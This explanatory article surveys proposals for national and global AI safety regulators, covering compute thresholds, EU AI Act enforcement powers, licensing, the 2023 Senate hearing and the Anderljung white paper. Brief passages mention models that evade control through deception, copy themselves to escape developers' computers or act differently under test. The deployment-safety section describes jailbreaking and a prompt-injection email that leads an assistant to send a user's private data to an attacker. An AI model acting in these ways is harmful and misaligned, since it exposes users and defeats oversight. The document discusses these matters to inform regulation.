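# An AI safety regulator: the case for national watchdogs and for a single global body

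## What a safety regulator for AI would do

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set and enforce safety duties. Many countries have one for aircraft, another for medicines and a third for nuclear plants. For artificial intelligence (AI), the open questions are whether a country should create a dedicated safety regulator, which the press usually calls a "watchdog", and whether there should be a single one for the world. Someone may want a strong national agency but think a global one unworkable, or may think national agencies achieve little while developers can move abroad. The case for either kind of body depends largely on which developers it would cover, what it could find out about them and what it could make them do.

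### The models it would cover

Proposals for such a body concentrate on frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The dangers the paper lists include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out destructive cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition covers models that *could* have such capabilities because many of the proposed duties apply before anyone knows whether a given model has them. It excludes narrow systems, such as one built only to design toxic molecules, because the paper considers more targeted rules better suited to them. The paper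 acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise to use in a law.

Legislators have therefore chosen a measure they can count, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps on a computer. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a model falls under the rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI, above 10²⁵ operations. A former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so a developer would need about 53,000 of them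 running for a week to reach the European threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

The measure is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that rents out the computers can confirm it without seeing the model. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a worse guide to the harm it might cause. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more compute would. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should be a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. *Risk thresholds for frontier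 AI* (2024) takes the same position.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Partway through, its own testers find that the unfinished model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. The company still wants to release the model two months later, with filters meant to block such requests. What happens next depends on the regulator's powers.

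Under voluntary testing, the authority learns what the company chooses to show it. If the company invites them, government testers may examine the model before release and may well find the intrusion problem themselves, but they cannot make the company wait. American arrangements are voluntary. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024, and their extension to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. An agreement without legal force can still influence a company. OpenAI delayed a model in mid-2026 at the government's request, though it protested.

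Registration adds a legal duty to tell the authority that a covered model or training run exists, but the developer does not need permission. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The imaginary company knows from its own plans that it will cross the threshold, so its notice may be due before training begins. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody declared, and it must publish a list of the models in this class. The authority then knows who is building what and can compel the notice and the figures behind it. The run still goes ahead, and registration alone would not reveal the intrusion result.

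A company might hide a training run from the regulator. To help detect this, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised reports of how operators use their chips. In one scheme, the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

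Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the authority when something has gone wrong. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report accidents above a certain severity, and the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. Whether the imaginary company must report its test result depends on the wording of the law, since the model has so far harmed no one. The duty to report would be much clearer if the model had escaped the test environment and entered another firm's network. The authority can require the developer to explain what happened, and over time it can compare accidents across companies that would not share them with each other. It still relies on developers to notice incidents and report them candidly, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues also want legal protection for whistleblowers.

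An independent audit is an examination of a developer or its model by an outside body that reports its findings. It lets the authority check the company's own account, provided the auditors get enough access. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to do so. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), and the computers that host the model, along with every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try. With that access, auditors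 could repeat the intrusion tests with and without the filters. Even if they found that the filters fail, the company could still release the model, because the power to audit compels only access.

Corrective orders and fines close that gap. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, a developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information carries the same penalty. The imaginary company would probably negotiate with the authority first and offer to open the intrusion capability only to vetted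 security firms, and the Commission would probably make that offer binding. If the Commission sought a fine instead, the company would have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under the powers described so far, a company may proceed until the authority finds fault. Under licensing, it may not train or release a covered model without the authority's permission, which can later be withdrawn. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and bases it on the American agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. A deployment licence resembles the approval of a drug, in that the developer may build and test the model but must satisfy the regulator before wide release. A development licence is required before training, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor needs a construction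 permit as well as a licence to operate. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons why a deployment licence may not be enough. Thieves or insiders can take a model before release, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months without ever selling it. They consider licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate.

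Licensing also moves the burden of proof to the developer. Anderljung and Korinek's 2024 essay *Frontier AI Regulation* (distinct from the 2023 white paper of the same title) describes a "safety case", in which the developer uses evidence to argue that its system poses no unacceptable risk and the regulator probes the argument. The imaginary company would file one before training, setting out the abilities it expects the system to have, its defences against theft and its testing plan. The intrusion result would undermine that case, and the regulator could require a revised one before the company continued. Belfield envisages a regulator that can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before it agrees to a release. Under licensing, doubt about the filters would delay the release, whereas under corrective orders the regulator would have to build a case against the company.

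A power to stop training or release goes further still, because the authority can use it at once and against something already under way. The Commission has a version of this power under the July 2026 regulation. Before opening formal proceedings, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent, serious damage threatens and the developer appears, on first examination, to have broken the Act. Such an order could make the imaginary company miss its release date, but Article 93, which covers restricting, withdrawing and recalling models, does not mention halting training. Belfield proposes halting training runs that break rules such as the duty to give notice, and making a company's access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance.

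Legal powers to stop an AI system are rare. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only one of these provisions, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, applies to general-purpose models. A legal power may also be useless without the technical means to carry it out. Perez examined 632 reported incidents of AI harm in which a stop was possible but absent, and judged that legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Among systems that act over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. These figures are a weak guide to frontier models. Most of the incidents involve deepfakes, misinformation or biased decisions, and the legal share is large in part because Perez's rules counted harmful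 AI-generated content as a legal gap. The 35 cases are a small sample and mostly involve vehicles and robots.

### Where the powers could sit

The body that tests AI models need not be the one that regulates them. A safety institute, as governments have used the term, examines models and gives advice but cannot order a developer to do anything. Anderljung and Korinek wrote in January 2024 that it was unclear what the US government could do if the Department of Commerce learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A regulator without testers must take the developer's evidence largely on trust. One body can do both jobs, or the regulator can draw on a separate institute's findings.

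A government could give the regulatory powers to a new agency with its own staff and a single task, or to an office inside an existing ministry, which is quicker to set up and closer to ministers. Anderljung and Korinek suggest a middle course, a new federal body in the US Department of Commerce that would rely on the department's testing institute for expertise. The EU's AI Office sits within the European Commission. According to JD Supra's legal briefing *The EU AI Act*, national market authorities handle most cases under the Act, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office.

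Existing sector regulators could also oversee AI. An aviation or medicines authority already knows the setting in which an AI system might fail, and has inspectors and penalties. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which anyone can use for almost anything, because some of its gravest risks belong to no sector. Anderljung and Korinek list American powers that officials might stretch to cover such a model, from the president's emergency authority to the Federal Trade Commission's rules on unfair business practices, but note that Congress designed none of them for this purpose.

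Governments might instead license private auditors and require developers to hire them. Private firms can often pay specialists more than a ministry can, and a public authority would then supervise a few auditors instead of examining every model itself. There is a conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays its own examiner, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) devotes an appendix to this problem. One precaution appears in the Commission's rules for its own outside experts, which require it to consider, before an appointment, any contract between the expert and a developer during at least the previous twelve months. Private auditors would supply only findings, so a public body would still have to issue the orders and fines.

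The last option is to house the regulator in an international body. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would start by testing frontier models and work up to trial inspections of data centres. National regulators would remain, and the agency would harmonise their rules and monitor whether they followed them. A companion treaty would bar any state without a certified national regime from importing the most advanced chips. A country would therefore need a working regulator of its own before it could take full part in the global scheme.

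## The first proposals, 2016 to 2022

Both ideas are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Elon Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 that he was inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", a remark that Matthew Scherer quotes in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Over the next few years several scholars and practising lawyers worked out what such oversight might involve. Those who wrote about national agencies mostly had self-driving cars, trading programs and medical software in mind, and their designs suit such products better than they suit frontier AI.

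### Certification in exchange for lighter liability

When a product injures someone in the United States, the usual remedy is a tort suit for compensation, and the threat of one is supposed to make companies careful. Scherer, a practising lawyer, thought courts were good at establishing what happened in one accident but poor at judging a new technology. They can act only after the harm. Juries hear about the feature that failed but little about the technology's wider risks and benefits, and they often hear it from experts the two sides have hired. Lawyers also choose cases for the likely payout, so they might pursue cases about self-driving cars and ignore a more dangerous system.

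An agency's specialists could examine a system before it hurt anyone, but they would first have to find it. Scherer expected that developers could build AI with little physical infrastructure, in many places at once, from components not designed to work together. He still thought regulation was feasible, partly because large corporations were doing more and more of the work. His worry about hidden projects is now less serious for frontier models, because they need enormous computing power.

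His proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act would create an agency that could certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. A developer would test its system in a closed environment, such as computers with no network connection, and give the agency the complete source code and the test results. The agency would run its own tests and judge the system against published standards, which might cover the risk of physical harm and ways to keep the system under human control. It could also limit a certificate to particular settings. If a developer wanted to extend a certificate from cars to aircraft, the agency could offer a quicker review.

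Certification would determine which liability rules apply in a lawsuit. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a worker's hand. If the agency had certified the software, the worker would have to prove that someone was negligent in designing, making or operating it. If it hadn't, liability would be strict, so she would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so she could collect the whole sum from any company in the supply chain, including the dealer who sold the robot, and that company would have to recover the others' shares itself. Dealers would therefore have good reason to inspect uncertified software or refuse to sell it. If a company had altered certified software, the court would decide at what point it ceased to be the approved version and lost the protection of certification.

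Scherer preferred liability to prohibition because he feared that an agency able to ban products would stifle useful ones. But the threat of damages deters a company only if it could pay them, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Scherer wrote that regulation after the fact might fail against an autonomous system that posed a catastrophic risk, and that an approval process like the one for medicines might then be necessary. Later versions of his bargain replace the agency with private certifiers. Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* would free certified developers from all tort liability in a participating state, far more than Scherer offered. MeriTalk describes a campaign by the organisation Fathom for voluntary certificates that developers could cite in defence against negligence claims.

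### Approval before sale

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, wanted the stricter system. His blog post *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016) begins with a crash in California a few weeks earlier, in which a Google self-driving car hit a bus. The car had failed to stop when the bus didn't yield, and Google's engineers were unsure how much the car was to blame. Tutt's full article of the same name (2017) drew on the legal scholar Ryan Calo's 2014 proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission.

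Tutt thought such uncertainty would defeat tort and criminal law. Courts know roughly when a person is negligent, but nobody has settled how to judge negligence by a program, which might cause a small collision to avoid a large one. Even with an agreed standard, investigators might be unable to tell whether a recruitment program had rejected women because of a programmer's mistake, skewed training data or chance. If one firm wrote the code, another supplied the data and a customer adapted the result, a court would struggle to divide responsibility among them.

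Medicines present a similar difficulty. Nobody can fully predict a drug's side effects, and doctors may prescribe it without knowing exactly how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires trials before sale, and Tutt proposed a similar agency for algorithms. A developer would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. Most software would be exempt, because the agency would scrutinise only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types. Tutt sketched a scale from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, through "black boxes" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, to Type 4, software capable of recursively improving itself.

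Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car shows what approval could require. The car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 percent statistical confidence. Tutt took this limit from the risk of driving in 2012. Even a car that had no fatal accidents would need to drive about 265 million miles to meet the standard, because a car exactly as dangerous as the limit would have a 5 percent chance of driving that far without one. A general-purpose model is harder still to approve this way, since there is no unit like the mile for measuring its use.

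Tutt argued for one federal agency over state regulators or the existing sector agencies, because he thought such algorithms needed pooled expertise and uniform rules. He expected developers to welcome preemption (federal law overriding state law) and some protection from later lawsuits. He answered likely objections by pointing to the history of the FDA, whose opponents had repeatedly lost to public demand for protection from health crises. That history suggests how an AI regulator might be created, but it is weaker evidence that one would work well. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* later took up his analogy and warned of box-ticking and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the industry it oversees.

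### A forum that might become a regulator

A national agency of either kind would have little control over developers abroad. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised their 2018 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They argued that one country's AI rules affect people in others, that governments have limited ability and willingness to manage those effects, and that anyone subject to several regimes may face conflicting demands. They wanted to bring governments together before each had adopted rules that would be politically difficult to withdraw.

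The organisation would start as an informal forum, hosted by a neutral country, where governments would work with companies and academics. It would issue recommendations, guidelines and standards, which international lawyers call soft law. Hard law, by contrast, consists of binding duties that are precise or can be clarified later, and that an outside body interprets and enforces.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected that AI would probably need hard law in the end, because violations would be difficult to detect, states could gain much by cheating, and only a body with powers of its own could enforce the rules and settle disputes. But they saw no prospect of governments agreeing to such a body at the outset. AI bears on national security, so states would be reluctant to share information or hand decisions to outsiders. No one yet knew which problems would need rules, or how quickly those problems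 would change. An informal forum would be cheap to set up and easy to adjust, and it would give governments time to gain expertise and find out where they agreed. They compared formal and informal arrangements on six points, including sovereignty, secrecy and cost, and concluded that governments should start with an informal one.

Their main precedent was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a comparatively loose arrangement from 1947 that grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO). Other forums never made that change. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, has remained informal but is still influential. So a forum can be useful without becoming a regulator, but nothing in the design ensures that it will become one. The plan relies on experience of working together to persuade states to grant powers they were unwilling to grant at the start.

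By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith were no longer sure that the world needed a new organisation. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had opened an AI Policy Observatory, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, was drafting standards on AI ethics. They thought a new body would be counterproductive if an existing one could take on the role. The OECD would first need a way to represent non-member countries.

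### One body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether a central institution was desirable in the first place. They defined centralisation as placing authority over a subject with a single umbrella body, as is largely the case in trade but much less so in environmental policy, which has hundreds of separate agreements. They left open what a central AI body would do. It might handle only high-risk uses such as cyberwarfare, or only large-scale computing power. They drew six considerations from the history of other international institutions. Two favour one body, two favour several, and two depend on the design.

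Political power is an argument for a single global body. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, but because no body had authority over both ozone and climate policy, the contradiction lasted for almost three decades before governments amended the treaty. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. This is good evidence that a central body can be strong, though that strength may well have made the environmental treaties worse.

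A single body is also cheaper, and easier for poorer participants to follow. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements, each with its own secretariat, meetings and reporting duties, have produced what scholars call treaty congestion. Rich states can bear the cost more easily than poor ones. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI, where simultaneous meetings around the world strained civil society groups and each organisation had to hire its own machine learning experts, who were scarce. If those groups drop out while companies can still afford to attend, the companies gain influence.

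Central institutions, however, are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 percent cut in tariffs under GATT. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut among 125 parties. Both negotiations took place within the same trade regime, so the comparison mainly shows that more members mean longer talks. That is still a problem for a global AI body, which would need many members and have to keep up with a fast-moving technology. Cihon and colleagues add that agreement is especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, as they do in AI.

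A central body may also be brittle once built. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. A single body gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful companies and states are also best able to send representatives to every meeting of a fragmented system. More importantly, if one of several institutions fails, the others carry on, whereas a failed central body could discredit later attempts or stand in their way. Governments can reduce this danger by renegotiating regularly or by including clauses that end an agreement unless its members renew it.

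The other argument for several bodies is that any treaty has to trade the number of members against the strictness of its rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, leaving it with few legal obligations, so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. The United States still left later. A central AI body needs strict rules and the membership of the leading AI powers, which are the states most likely to resist such rules. Separate agreements would let them accept some obligations while refusing others. One suggestion for military AI was to have different treaties on testing, liability and limits to use.

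Forum shopping, the practice of moving an issue to whichever institution suits one's interests, can help or harm. Developed countries moved the question of intellectual property in trade from one United Nations body to another and then to the WTO, where they got what they wanted despite developing countries' protests. But campaigners and sympathetic states used the same tactic to secure the treaty banning landmines, after talks in the established forum had made too little progress. Forum shopping had also already happened with AI. After Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 group of rich democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD. A central body might prevent such moves, and whether that helped or harmed would depend on how well the body worked.

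The evidence on policy coordination is also mixed. A single institution can keep its rules consistent, as the WTO has done in trade. Separate institutions sometimes manage this without a central body. For example, several have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, often at the request of the United Nations climate conference. They can also try different policies and learn from one another. But GATT and many regional and sectoral trade treaties took decades to come together in the WTO. There may not be that much time to coordinate AI policy, and some measures, such as controls on computing power, would affect almost every use of AI at once.

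Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body would be worth having if it were powerful, adaptable and responsible for a manageable set of related issues. A badly designed one that governments could not easily replace might be worse than fragmentation. Their conclusion also depends on politics, because the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO may owe their strength more to American support than to their structure. This considerably weakens the historical argument for centralisation, which relies heavily on the WTO. For the time being, the paper recommended monitoring existing bodies to see whether their rules conflicted, whether they worked together, and whether any took up neglected problems such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare. Governments could then use the results to decide on further centralisation.

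*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory of AI governance initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, 166 by international organisations and 154 by national authorities. Tallberg and colleagues found no core regulatory body among them and described the result as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions without a single head. The inventory does not measure how well the initiatives fit together, so it cannot show whether the separate bodies were filling gaps or just growing in number.

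## The licensing agency proposed in Washington in 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. The subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording of software imitating his voice to read remarks that ChatGPT had written. The three witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI systems; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), all three wanted some regulation but disagreed about whether it required a new agency.

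Many of the senators were thinking of social media. A provision known as Section 230 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and senators of both parties regretted the results. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall another time when large companies had pleaded with the Senate to regulate them.

### Three positions on an agency

The Republican John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit models against those standards. When Lindsey Graham, another Republican, suggested that losing a licence could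 put a company out of business, Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

Altman wanted licences for the far more powerful systems that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), not for the AI that existed then. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers working below the licensing threshold would face lighter rules.

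The Democrat Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold for licensing should lie. Altman said that an amount of compute would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a list of capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. The agency could apply such a list only to an existing model, so a licence to begin training would still need a compute threshold. Persuasion is also a loose criterion, since an ordinary chatbot can change someone's mind.

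Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's review of medicines. A developer would have to show that its product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine the case. He had in mind products that reach 100 million people. A company could first release a product to one million or ten million and find the problems while fewer people were exposed. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them. Marcus's alarm began with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that advised a journalist to get a divorce. He would have withdrawn it temporarily, but Microsoft did not. He thought the agency should have Cabinet rank because AI posed so many risks and required so much expertise and coordination.

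Altman's and Marcus's agencies would therefore have covered different products. A popular but unreliable chatbot would need Marcus's review but might never need Altman's licence. A model that could help design a pathogen would need Altman's licence even if only a few laboratories used it, but might never have enough users to need Marcus's review. A regulator worried about both would need two thresholds, one for capability and one for number of users.

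One of Marcus's own examples also shows a limit of review before release. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins that connected ChatGPT to other software, outside programmers had built Auto-GPT, an open-source program that could directly access the internet and write code. Marcus wanted an external agency to check the cybersecurity of such a product before release. But anyone reviewing the original plugins would have had to guess what other people would build next, so the power to monitor and recall products matters as much as the first review.

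Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess its effects, including any bias. PBS's *Watch live OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* reported that she disagreed with the other two witnesses' proposals in her prepared remarks. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so," though she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence.

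Her reason was that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and she did not want to delay that work while Congress built something new. But she agreed with the Democrat Chris Coons that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. Later Cory Booker, also a Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble, specialised agency as well, and she said "absolutely". Pressed on whether Congress should work on one, she replied that it should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand new risks, then said yes. By the end of the hearing, IBM's position was closer to wanting a new agency to wait than to opposing one outright.

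### The argument for a dedicated regulator

The case for a dedicated regulator rests on four premises. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Developers know far more about their models than the government does. Existing agencies oversee particular uses of AI, while some of the danger arises during training or comes from users whom no agency oversees. If these premises are true, markets and current law will leave serious risks unchecked, and a public body with authority over developers could reduce them.

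Anderljung and colleagues begin their case for guardrails with the harm to outsiders, which economists call a negative externality. Suppose a company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model two months early, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so society would be better off with the delay. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that even if every victim wins in court, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, less than it would gain by releasing early.

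Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed lawsuits as an alternative to the agency. He said that federal agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply give people harmed by AI a federal right to sue. Marcus replied that a case can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful on its own. He is probably right about harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as injuries from false medical advice. The threat is a weak deterrent to catastrophe, as Scherer had recognised in 2016.

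Marcus testified that competition with Microsoft over internet search had forced Alphabet, Google's parent company, to rush out products and give less weight to safety. A company that spends two more months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. Requiring every company to do the same tests removes that disadvantage, but only among companies the regulator can reach. Altman himself warned that a badly designed agency might slow American industry while China or another country moved ahead.

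The government knows so little partly because the companies are secretive. OpenAI had not disclosed what data it used to train GPT-4, which Marcus said hampers outside testing. If the test questions, or ones very like them, were in the training data, the model may score well only because it has memorised the answers. Testers who cannot see the data cannot tell how the model will perform on something new. A legal power to inspect would help, provided the regulator could understand what it found. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise.

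Montgomery contested the premise about existing agencies with a good example. A lender that discriminates because it relied on an AI tool is already responsible under current law. However, the Democrat Mazie Hirono pointed out that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so its developer cannot be assigned to one category of use. Anderljung and colleagues add that rules for easily identified users, such as hospitals or power companies, would miss criminals and hostile governments. They consider sector rules valuable but expect them to leave some of the gravest risks uncovered.

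The four premises make a strong case for some public authority that can set rules for developers and inspect their work. They do not establish that it must be a new agency or issue licences. Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, each dealing with a different problem, such as emissions or road safety. Marcus favoured a single body for practical reasons, namely expertise and coordination, which a well-staffed office in an existing department might also provide.

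### Three problems with frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues published a much more detailed case in a July 2023 white paper. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with researchers at universities and think tanks. Not every author endorsed every claim, and none committed an employer to the proposals. The paper acknowledged that existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities that could threaten public safety on a large scale. It argued that regulators should nevertheless assume the next generation might have them, because current models were already very capable and nobody could reliably predict which ones would become dangerous. It also identified three problems that make such models hard to regulate.

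The paper calls one of these the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error on its training task usually falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Researchers had reported such jumps in unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and doing modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Other researchers disputed that the jumps were real, but the paper's argument does not depend on them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform.

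Users also find or add abilities after release. Some discovered that a model solves problems better when they ask it to reason step by step. Customers can train a model further on their own data, or connect it to a calculator or a search engine. Faults can stay hidden too. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A model may even behave differently in tests than in use. A certificate based on one round of testing would therefore go out of date.

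The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably control what a released model does. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an email might look harmless to its recipient but contain text that causes an AI assistant to send the recipient's private data to the attacker. Whether a use is harmful can also depend on context that the developer never sees. The same edit to someone's photograph may be art if the person has agreed to it and disinformation if not. Developers also cannot design specific safeguards against capabilities they do not know about.

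The proliferation problem arises because advanced AI models cost far more to create than to use. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so many more people could misuse a finished model than could build one. They might get it because the developer published it, a competitor reproduced it, or someone stole it.

Anderljung and colleagues list several cases of AI capabilities spreading quickly. Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had a model that outperformed it on many tests. The paper cautions that these cases may not be typical and that some were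 harmless or beneficial. DeepMind's success shows that one rich laboratory can catch up with another, but not that a criminal group could. The LLaMA leak is the most relevant to a regulator, because copying the files took no technical skill and the developer's restrictions failed almost at once.

The three problems are worse together. A developer might publish a model without knowing that it can help plan an attack, and thousands of people might copy it before anyone discovers the ability. A regulator could not retrieve those copies later. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want regulation to begin during development and continue after release. They say that openly published models are an important public good, but suggest that developers hold back the most capable ones until they can show that release is safe.

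### Standards, visibility and compliance

The paper proposes three "building blocks" for regulation. The first is safety standards, which experts and other affected groups would write together, perhaps under government coordination. Lawmakers could make the standards binding later. At a minimum, a developer would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and would let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the developer released the model freely, released it with safeguards or kept it back. If someone later discovered a significant new ability, the developer would repeat the assessment. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise lists risk assessments and security measures among the duties a law could impose.

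Anderljung and colleagues also suggest stricter standards for frontier models, though they say these practices need more development. One is to assess risks before training begins. Another is to avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, which would presumably make surprises less likely.

The second building block is visibility into what developers are doing, which a regulator needs to write sensible rules and find the right companies. The paper therefore recommends registration, reporting duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection. It suggests starting with models trained on more than a very large amount of compute, and mentions 10²⁶ operations, probably more than any model had used by then. The former US executive order later used the same number.

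The last building block is compliance, and the paper leaves the main choice open. Developers could certify themselves voluntarily, but the paper says this would probably be insufficient. A government could empower a supervisory authority to identify and punish violations, or it could require a licence for release and possibly for training. The paper warns against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

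The proliferation problem favours licensing, since punishing a developer after release cannot undo the release. Models could also be stolen before release, which supports requiring permission before training. But because of the unexpected capabilities problem, the official who grants a licence may know no more than the developer about what the model can do. A licence would be useful mainly for requiring testing and security at the right time, and the regulator would still need supervisory powers afterwards. Licensing and supervision are best used together, with licences required only for the few models whose release could do irreversible damage.

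### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for a law, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline combined the agency that Altman and Marcus had asked for with the right to sue that Hawley had proposed. It is short and consists of recommendations under five headings. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

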